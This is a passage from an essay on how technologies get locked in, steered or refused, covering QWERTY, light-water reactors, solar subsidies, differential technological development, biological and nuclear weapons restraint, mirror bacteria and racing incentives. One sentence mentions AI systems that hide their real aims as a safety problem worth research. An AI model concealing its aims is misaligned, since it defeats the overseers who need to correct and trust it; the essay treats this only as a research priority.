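The best-known example of lock-in is the arrangement of letters on a keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that his typewriter jammed when its keys were in alphabetical order, so he rearranged them so that the typing bars came up from different directions. The Remington company built about 1,000 machines with the new layout, known as QWERTY after its first six letters. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and those purchases led more typists to learn it.

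The economic historian Paul David made the story famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). As evidence that the market had chosen badly, he cited a rival layout that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. US Navy experiments had suggested that typists retrained on it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence. They found the Navy's tests badly designed, and pointed out that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time. In a 1956 government test, ten typists practiced on his keyboard for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. With further training, they improved less than a group who had stayed with QWERTY. Other studies found that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of only a few percent.

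Liebowitz and Margolis also had a good theoretical objection. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large company could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit, without waiting for anyone else to switch. Companies didn't do this, which suggests that the gain was small. A weaker version of David's case still holds, in which early adoption explains why we use QWERTY but the choice has done little harm.

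*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix about the mathematics, still makes the stronger claim that the markets for typewriters and video recorders both locked in an inferior technology even though a superior one arrived later. But Betamax, the usual candidate for the superior video system, went on sale before VHS, so it was not the later arrival.

For the selection account, how much worse a design is matters more than whether it is worse at all. Competition can leave a slightly worse design in place indefinitely because nobody gains enough to justify switching, but somebody has reason to switch if the design is much worse.

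### A reactor for submarines

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. But in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early and developed them heavily to power submarines. Submarines need compact reactors, and the Navy's first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, used a pressurised-water reactor. The Navy's reactor group then led the design of the first large civilian nuclear plant in the United States, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. By the time other designs were ready for the market, utilities and manufacturers had years of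 experience with light water.

The US government supported civilian reactors too. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 percent of federal research spending just after the war, and that power reactors took about 40 percent of the commission's research budget on average. By 2005, a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents had been worth at least as much as all the commission's research on civilian reactors from 1954 to 1972, though this estimate is very uncertain. One stated aim was to keep America competitive in atomic energy.

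Because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, the United States wanted nuclear submarines quickly and wanted to be ahead in civilian reactors. Military competition led it to choose a reactor design that suited submarines. Increasing returns, rather than the rivalry itself, explain why power stations used the same design even though they have plenty of room.

It is less clear whether the world got a worse reactor. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says that light water blocked designs that were both safer and more economical, but those designs have had far less use, so estimates of their safety and cost are partly guesses. The record of the gas-cooled designs is not encouraging. Britain ordered its Dungeness B station in 1965, and it didn't produce electricity until 1983. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada and India still run heavy-water reactors.

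### Momentum and the timing of control

The users in Arthur's model are passive, but real technologies acquire employees and owners who have something to lose. Thomas Hughes, the historian of electricity supply, called the result technological momentum. In his view, society influences a young system more than the system influences society, but this reverses as the system acquires factories, trained engineers, regulations and debts.

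Hughes's clearest example is German chemistry. Before and during the First World War, the company BASF learned to make ammonia at high pressure, which Germany used for explosives when the British blockade cut off imported nitrates. After the war, BASF still had expensive plant and many engineers who knew how to use hydrogen at high pressure, so it looked for other uses for them, making first methanol and then petrol from coal. Synthetic petrol couldn't compete with cheap oil in the early 1930s, and in 1933 IG Farben, which had absorbed BASF, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government, which wanted fuel that an enemy couldn't blockade.

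In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why it is hard to intervene. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In Arthur's example, when A leads by 21 users, a subsidy of 21 per user would shift the market away from A, but 21 users may be too few to show that A is dangerous.

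Some organisations recommend acting earlier and learning faster. The OECD (2023) wants governments to build shared values into technologies "upstream", while engineers are still designing them. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, proposes experimental governance, in which regulators, developers and others work together from the start. Both proposals might produce information sooner, but people who help design a technology can still fail to foresee how millions of others will use it.

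Collingridge's own advice was to prefer technologies that are easy to correct. A government can follow this advice without knowing what will go wrong. All else being equal, it should choose many small power stations over a few huge ones, because it can stop after building ten if problems appear. But flexibility usually has drawbacks, and a state that expects a war may not accept them.

### What steers inventors

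Arthur's technologies improve simply because people adopt them. Economists who study directed technical change ask instead what inventors choose to work on. In 1932 John Hicks suggested that when labour becomes expensive relative to capital, inventors look for ways to save labour. Daron Acemoglu later developed the idea into a theory, and he, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied it to energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012).

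In that paper, the profit from clean-energy inventions relative to dirty-energy ones depends on relative prices, the relative size of the two markets, and how much inventors in each field already know. High prices favour research in the less advanced field, whose products are scarce. Market size and existing knowledge usually favour the more advanced one. If clean and dirty energy are good substitutes, customers mostly buy whichever is cheaper, and the more advanced field keeps attracting researchers.

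A simple example shows why a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect. Suppose dirty energy has a knowledge level of 100 and clean energy has 50, and all researchers choose the field where knowledge, multiplied by any subsidy, is higher. Their work adds 5 percent a year to that field's knowledge. Without a subsidy, they always choose dirty energy. A subsidy that slightly more than doubles the reward for clean research moves them all to clean energy, where knowledge reaches 104 after 15 years. The government can then end the subsidy, and researchers will stay because clean energy now has the higher knowledge level.

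Delay raises the cost of the subsidy. If the government waits 15 years, dirty knowledge will have grown to 208, and the subsidy must more than quadruple the reward and last 30 years. When clean and dirty energy are poor substitutes, temporary help may not be enough, because customers keep demanding some dirty energy and research on it stays profitable.

Aghion, Hémous and three colleagues tested parts of the theory on the car industry in a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They collected about 6,400 patents on clean technologies, such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and about 18,700 on internal combustion engines. About 3,400 companies and individuals held these patents. The paper counted only inventions valuable enough for the owner to seek protection in the United States, Europe and Japan.

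All companies in a country face the same fuel price, so a simple comparison would mix up the effect of fuel prices with everything else happening there. The researchers instead calculated an average fuel price for each company, including tax, giving more weight to countries where it had patented before. A 10 percent higher price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Companies were also more likely to produce new clean patents if they already had many, or if their inventors were in places where others had produced many. The same was true of dirty patents, so both kinds showed the path dependence that the theory predicts.

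In a simulation based on the researchers' estimates, accumulated clean patents overtook dirty ones after about 15 years if fuel prices stayed 40 percent above their 2005 level. That is a large rise for any elected government to impose, and the simulation assumes that companies would keep responding as they had before. Patents are also only a rough guide to the cars people drive. Still, the result suggests that a country can influence foreign inventors by taxing what its own drivers buy, without other countries' consent, if its market is big enough to matter to carmakers.

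### How solar power became cheap

The cost of solar panels fell from more than $100 per watt of capacity in 1976 to less than 40 cents in 2019, measured in 2019 dollars. Costs have fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the cost by 89 percent, but they require about a thousand times as many panels, and somebody has to buy panels while they are still expensive.

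Rivalry in space created some of the first demand for solar cells. American satellites carried them from 1958, and in *Technocalvinism* Drago counts an early market for renewable energy among the benefits of the space race. But satellites need few panels. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 the German parliament passed a law guaranteeing owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. Chinese manufacturers, often with help from local governments, built huge factories to supply Germany and other subsidised markets.

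Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. The figure depends on their model, because nobody can observe a world without the subsidies. Solar makers also borrowed techniques from the computer-chip industry, which might eventually have made panels cheaper even without subsidies. It is much less likely that panels would have become so cheap so soon, because few people would have bought them at the old prices.

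Drago, who wants AI to assist workers and not replace them, treats solar as evidence that people can steer technology. He overstates renewables' share of electricity production, which he puts at close to half. Renewables, including hydroelectric dams, produce about a third of the world's electricity, though they make up nearly half of generating capacity. But his main point is sound. The German law was a deliberate social choice, and German consumers paid for it through their electricity bills for years. Once panels were cheap, countries with no interest in the climate bought them to save money, so competition spread a technology that competition alone had not developed.

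### Changing the order of arrival

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. Solar power is the standard example of success with this approach. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States period, were already practising it when they spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacks impractical.

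Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours examples of three approaches. A safety device such as the seatbelt makes a dangerous technology less harmful, a countermeasure such as a vaccine protects people from a threat, and a substitute such as solar power removes the need for the harmful technology. He thinks somebody could have invented the seatbelt before the car.

Even if every feasible technology arrives eventually, policy can change which comes first. The introductory page *Differential technological development* notes that Bostrom considers and rejects the determinist objection that eventual arrival makes such efforts pointless. Suppose a dangerous technology and its remedy each have a 5 percent chance of arriving in any year. Both will almost certainly exist within a century, and each has about an even chance of coming first. If extra funding raises the remedy's chance to 10 percent a year, it comes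 first about two times in three. Slowing the dangerous technology to 2.5 percent a year instead has the same effect.

Dafoe calls differential development a very important idea but seriously doubts whether it is feasible. Anyone who tries it must first identify two workable paths. Investors pay well for knowledge of even one workable next step, so people who can identify two should be rare. They must then foresee where each path leads, including the later technologies it would make possible. Finally, they must add something that others wouldn't have done anyway. If the market would have produced a safety device two years later, the extra effort only makes it available two years sooner.

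The second doubt is the hardest to answer. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, shows that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield sounds defensive, but a country with one may be more willing to attack because it has less to fear from retaliation. Vaccines can help an attacker who keeps them for his own side. Bostrom's original paper recommended surveillance and superintelligence as ways of reducing risk, and Nielsen doubts that many people would now agree about either. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he adds that whether a weapon is catastrophic can depend on the order in which technologies arrive, such as whether a working missile shield comes before or after many countries have long-range missiles. He also quotes John von Neumann's 1955 warning that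 useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them.

Solar power suggests a partial reply. Its supporters needed to know only that burning coal causes harm and that solar panels make electricity without burning anything. They didn't have to predict a tree of inventions. Foresight is much easier when a harm is already visible and the remedy does the same job. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Dafoe, concluded in *Differential technology development* (2022) that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's impact and sometimes change its timing. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), kept that conclusion. This modest claim is enough to make the strategy worth trying where the evidence is good.

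Solar also helps answer the first doubt. Engineers already knew that the panels worked, and investors had passed them over because they were too expensive. Solar's backers therefore had to be willing to lose money for longer than a company could, but they didn't have to spot an opportunity that the market had missed.

The third doubt is a reason to choose carefully which work to support. Michael Nielsen recommends work on "non-market safety", or protection that customers won't pay for. Dafoe makes a similar argument about AI. Companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions, so he would put extra effort into problems they don't need to solve for today's products, such as systems that hide their real aims. Extra work still helps even if others would have done half of it anyway. In the example above, it would raise the remedy's chance of arriving from 5 to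 7.5 percent a year, and the remedy would come first about 60 percent of the time.

The seatbelt is a less encouraging example than Dafoe suggests. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Use rose after states began to fine people for not wearing them, starting with New York in 1984. Inventing the belt before the car would have put the two technologies in the right order, but drivers would still have needed a reason to wear it.

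## Technologies that were refused, delayed or given up

Restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that is feasible and offers some advantage. Tokugawa Japan, once the standard example, is unconvincing because it kept its guns and had no enemy that would have made better guns worth having.

People who refused a technology are hard to find, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. An army that adopts a weapon leaves behind factories, manuals and wrecks, while a committee that rejects one may leave only a memo. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that this makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember arms races and failed treaties, but proposals that came to nothing get little attention. When a state turns down a promising weapon, people often assume afterwards that it would never have worked.

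The United States worked on nuclear-powered aircraft for about fifteen years before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. Maas lists these aircraft among the technologies that governments abandoned, and gives risk and cost as the reasons. But a reactor with enough shielding to protect the crew was extremely heavy, and by 1961 long-range missiles could do much of a bomber's job. The Air Force probably didn't give up anything it could have used.

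Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment, and says that many of them need much more investigation. Even if every case were confirmed, we couldn't use the list to estimate how common restraint is, because nobody has counted the technologies that people could have refused and didn't. The confirmed cases would be most of the total if there had been 200 tempting technologies, but less than 1% if there had been 20,000.

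The delays in Maas's published cases have different causes. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills. Maas says electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, though heavy batteries and short range probably mattered at least as much. Of his six kinds of delay, only government policy is clearly a deliberate choice against a technology, and his example is the Tokugawa firearms ban.

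Maas's examples of abandonment are better. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton bomb that was never built. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks concern about risk, treaties or public opinion decided a few of these cases. He also finds that states more often held back unilaterally when development was long and uncertain, produced nothing profitable along the way, and belonged to a single institution. AI mostly lacks these features, so he doesn't think the list gives much reason for optimism about restraining it.

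### Temptations resisted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a narrower definition. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. A government that gives up a weapon for fear of killing its own crews doesn't qualify. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. Cases chosen this way can show that such restraint happens, but not how often it fails.

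AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group investigated. The first is geoengineering, here meaning releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The group estimates its value at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The second is nuclear power, which some countries have given up, losing $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group estimates that using them against Covid-19 would have saved $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives.

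These figures are rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which summarises the same research, says only that challenge trials might have saved "many thousands of lives" and billions or trillions of dollars. The group lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases, but has not investigated them.

In all three studies, restraint came largely from a social norm, which regulators enforced for nuclear power and challenge trials. Regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they have reason to refuse. In geoengineering, a small community of scientists kept the subject off limits for decades. After the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents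 of experiments have argued that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but that evidence is missing partly because they have prevented the experiments.

AI Impacts admits that it isn't clear who was tempted to pursue these technologies. Pfizer would have earned little more from releasing a vaccine a month earlier, even if the world would have gained enormously. A country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, so geoengineering would give it little advantage over its rivals. The absence of geoengineering is therefore weak evidence against Dafoe's theory, even if it would be worth trillions to the world.

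### Biological weapons

Weapons are a better test, since whoever has them can expect to gain an advantage over others. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. The country had been developing these weapons since the Second World War, and large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that they could work.

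The United States gave up biological weapons largely out of self-interest. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter or destroy an enemy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that biological weapons were so cheap that developing them further would mainly help weaker countries to threaten America. By this reasoning, the United States would be better off if nobody had them.

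The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it hidden inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

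Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. If he is right, the Soviet Union was competing with an American programme that no longer existed. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, but Soviet leaders had reason to oppose them because they would also have exposed the Soviet laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspectors would fail to detect cheating while learning the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories.

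The United States nevertheless kept to its renunciation after learning of the Soviet programme. This is easier to explain if it never thought the weapons were worth much than if restraint depends only on rivals doing the same.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed that an international authority should own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make material for atom bombs. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working.

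The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and refused to surrender its veto. Each plan would have left the other side exposed. Baruch's plan would have let inspectors search the Soviet Union while the Americans still had the only bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and tested one in August 1949.

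The next attempt was much less ambitious and more successful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their bombs for the time being, while the others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In 1963 Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. That estimate counts governments that only discussed a programme the same as South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

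Governments gave up nuclear weapons programmes for various reasons. The United States protected many of its allies and threatened to stop protecting South Korea and Taiwan if they built bombs. Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, dropped its programme in the 1960s after a long public argument. Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and both ran secret programmes to enrich uranium. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants, although neither had yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

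Inspectors could check compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because making bomb material takes large plants and a supply of uranium, though they have missed secret programmes, notably Iraq's before 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Forgetting how to make a bomb

In a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They distinguished knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, the judgement and skill that people learn by practice and from one another. American weapon designers told them that a newcomer needed years alongside experienced colleagues to judge whether a design would work. Computer programs only approximated an explosion, so designers had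 to know when to trust the results.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long other countries took to build a first bomb. Most took as long as the wartime American project or longer, although they knew a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but didn't test one until four years after Hiroshima. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American bomb, but didn't test its own until 1952. A country also has to find uranium and build reactors, which takes years even for people who know exactly what to do, so these delays are weaker evidence than they seem.

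A later episode supports them better. When the United States began to refurbish an old warhead in the 2000s, it had trouble making a classified material codenamed Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory had three young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public information. The laboratory apparently judged their design workable. The experiment produced only a paper design, but it suggests that a country would need less tacit knowledge for a crude first weapon than for a modern warhead.

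MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a country returning to nuclear weapons after a long ban would have to reinvent part of the technology, though they didn't claim that the knowledge would vanish for good. If they are right, a ban becomes easier to keep as the designers retire, but better computers and machine tools make it harder.

### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 Kennedy committed the government to help pay for a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tupolev Tu-144. An American manufacturer was unlikely to build one without public money, and the government agreed to pay most of the development cost.

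The main objection to the American supersonic airliner was the sonic boom, which follows a supersonic aircraft along its whole path. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to about 1,250 booms over six months, and by the end about a quarter of residents said they couldn't learn to live with them. Opponents also worried about airport noise, the upper atmosphere and the expense. Supporters warned that America would lose a large market to Europe and the Soviet Union. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, with a Senate vote of 51 to 46.

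The rivals went ahead and gained very little. Only British Airways and Air France flew Concorde in regular service, with 14 aircraft between them, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. But members of Congress couldn't have known this in 1971, when forecasts of several hundred sales were common. They gave up a project they thought might be valuable, so their decision showed more restraint than the outcome suggests.

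Congress refused to pay for Boeing's supersonic airliner but did not forbid anyone to build it. Boeing could have found private money but didn't. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over its land, which also denied Concorde most routes across America. A country with a big enough market can thus reduce what its rivals gain from a technology it has refused. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to remove the ban.

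### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg, so that the resulting person can pass the change on. It became much easier after 2012, when biologists adapted a bacterial defence called CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use the technique in a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

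In November 2018, He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, trying to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously. The father had HIV, but doctors could already safely prevent an infected father from passing it on, so the girls risked unintended mutations for very little benefit. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

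The restraint therefore lasted about six years after CRISPR arrived, until one small team broke it. No rush of similar attempts followed. A survey published in 2020 found 75 countries that prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none that expressly allowed it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so few need editing. Commercial interest has still grown. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

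### Mirror-image bacteria

The effort to prevent mirror life began before anyone could create it. Many of life's molecules could exist in left- and right-handed forms, but living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses and most antibiotics depend on the shape of a bacterium's molecules, so they might not work against a mirror bacterium.

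In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. Several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds during the analysis, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by the hosts of a Singapore conference on the subject.

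They gave up very little by changing their minds. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity. Mirror bacteria could produce mirror molecules, which make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But chemists are getting better at making the molecules directly, so nobody would need the bacteria.

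Not everyone accepts that the danger is great. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*, 2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and chemists could make mirror versions of others. The Singapore hosts reply that antibiotics work much less well without help from the immune system. They concede that many of the predicted harms are extrapolations and that nobody could confirm some of them without making the organism.

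Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, suggests that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Nobody can yet make a mirror ribosome (the structure that builds a cell's proteins) or a fully self-sustaining synthetic cell of the ordinary, non-mirror kind. But earlier in 2026, University of Minnesota researchers reported a synthetic cell that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations.

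In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. United Nations University reports that the board proposed a global forum to define "red lines". UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a moratorium, but no binding global ban exists. In July the United States Government (2026) classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. The government acknowledges in the same policy that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation, and the funding ban does not cover most purely computational research.

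The hardest disagreement is about where research should stop. WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome, while others want one as a research tool or to make drugs. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that a limit set just short of disaster is a bad one, because a small breach would be enough to cause it. An earlier limit is safer, but it rules out more useful work and gives people more reason to break it.

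Other restraints can survive a violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme didn't force the United States to resume its own, and He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment didn't start a race. But a mirror bacterium that escaped might spread irreversibly, so RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that the usual approach of managing harms as they appear won't work. If five laboratories could make one and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that none would do so over 30 years would be 0.99^150, or about 22 percent. With 50 laboratories, each one's annual chance would have to fall to about 0.1 percent to keep the same odds.

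Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a RAND report, says somebody might try to create mirror life because they don't believe the warnings, think they can control the risk, or want a weapon. The report advises the United States to work with China from the start, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent.

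### Does restraint depend on having a substitute?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explain such cases in *The future of AI is already written* by arguing that people can easily restrict a technology if an alternative works about as well and costs nearly the same. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas. But if a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, they argue, efforts to prevent it will fail. They run an AI company and apply the argument to AI, but the claim is general and can be tested against historical cases.

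The claim implies that restraint lasts only where the advantage forgone is small. If a technology is worth *V* to somebody and the best substitute is worth *S*, that advantage is *V* − *S*. It is small when the substitute is good or the technology was never worth much.

| Case | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Capable actors | Verification | How long restraint lasted, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
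| Biological weapons, United States | Small | Nuclear weapons | Several states in 1969, more now | Hard | Since 1969 |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Small | Nuclear weapons | As above | Hard | Never began, despite the treaty |
| Baruch Plan | Very large | None | Very few in 1946 | Possible, with intrusive inspection | Never began; the two sides didn't trust each other |
| Nuclear weapons, states that stopped short | Large if threatened | An ally's protection, for some | Dozens | Moderately hard | Decades for most; North Korea broke out |
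| Supersonic airliner, United States | Small in hindsight | Ordinary jets | Three programmes | Easy | Since 1971 |
| Heritable genome editing | Small so far | Embryo testing | Many laboratories | Hard | About six years; one team broke it |
| Geoengineering | Very large, but shared | Cutting emissions, at higher cost | Many states | Easy at full scale | Decades, so far |
| Mirror bacteria | Very small | Chemical synthesis | None yet | Hard | Since 2024; nobody can yet break it |

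The airliner, genome editing, the American decision on biological weapons and the failure of the Baruch Plan all fit the claim that restraint fails without substitutes. Mirror bacteria fit too, but a prohibition on something that nobody can make and hardly anyone wants is a weak test. Soviet leaders had thousands of nuclear warheads as a substitute and built biological weapons anyway. This doesn't contradict the claim, but it shows that substitutes alone can't explain who holds back.

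Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though dozens could probably have built them. Barnett and colleagues, however, say that many countries developed them, and use them as their main example of irreplaceable technology. An ally's protection can substitute for having nuclear weapons, which explains why Germany and Japan have none. It doesn't explain why Sweden has none, and it is a poor explanation for Argentina and Brazil.

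A defender of the claim can reply, probably correctly, that neither Argentina nor Brazil gave up much, because they had little to fear from each other by 1991. But they had little to fear partly because each could see the other holding back. A bomb is worth more to a country whose rival may be building one, so an agreement that both sides can check lowers *V* for both. The size of the advantage therefore depends partly on what governments have agreed, although the claim treats it as a fact about the technology.

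Geoengineering contradicts the claim only if "advantage" means advantage to the world. Its value to the world is huge, and the alternative costs far more, but its value to any one country is much smaller and lies mostly in the future.

Barnett and colleagues' other examples have a different weakness. They cite the failure of Catholic monarchies to control printing, of Britain to stop the export of industrial machinery, and of the United States to restrict encryption in the 1990s. In each case people could easily copy or smuggle the technology, which may explain the failure better than the lack of substitutes does. Bomb material is hard to copy and germs are easy to hide, so ease of detection probably matters as much as *V* − *S*.

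Whether the claim can be refuted depends on what counts as a failure of restraint. If a single adopter anywhere is enough, almost no restraint on a weapon can succeed, and 180 countries without the bomb are irrelevant. If the claim is about each country, evidence against it would be a country that faces a serious threat, has no protector and could build a decisive weapon, but doesn't for a generation. As with Dafoe's conditions, researchers would have to measure the weapon's advantage separately from whether the country built it, for example from military plans or budgets. Sweden in the 1960s comes fairly close to such a case, though its leaders may privately have counted on American help.

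### Delay and permanent refusal

Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can delay a technology but doubt that they can forgo it. They acknowledge that human cloning looks like an exception, but reply that it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. This may be right about cloning, but any refusal can be described as a delay, because no finite record can prove that it is permanent.

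We can learn little from the record so far about whether a restraint is permanent. If a restraint has a 1 percent chance of breaking in any year, it has about a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years and a 95 percent chance of breaking within three hundred. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, so even if every member had obeyed it, the record would fit either a permanent ban or one that eventually fails. The difference would not matter to most of the people the convention protects.

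Delaying a technology can also change whether people still want it later. Embryo testing improved while clinics held back from editing embryos, so editing now has less to offer. Nuclear power is the clearest example. AI Impacts reports that reactors got cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to raise costs and reduce the number built. With fewer plants to learn from, engineers had less chance to make later ones cheap and safe. If a country bans reactors for thirty years, there may be nobody who wants to build one when the ban ends.

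## How racing changes rivals' speed, aims and caution

Congress gave up the American supersonic airliner despite warnings that rivals would take the market, but other competitors who feared losing have hurried instead. In a race, rivals benefit from being first and can go faster by sacrificing something else, such as quality or safety. A race can change what people work on, and how carefully, within months, while selection can take generations to change which technologies a society uses.

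### Choosing the quick project

Racing can affect what researchers aim at. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) model firms that choose among research projects that differ in difficulty and value. They find that firms race to finish easy projects even when harder ones would be worth more.

Suppose two companies can each develop a quick version of a drug, worth 10 to whoever sells it, or a better version, worth 12. Whichever drug comes first takes the whole market, and in any month a company working on the quick version is twice as likely to finish as one working on the better version. A company with no rival and no hurry would develop the better drug. If two rivals both work on it, each wins half the time and expects to earn 6. If one switches to the quick version, it wins two times out of three and expects 6.7. Once its rival has switched, a company expects 5 if it switches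 too and 4 if it doesn't. Both therefore develop the quick drug and expect 5 each, although each would expect 6 if both developed the better one.

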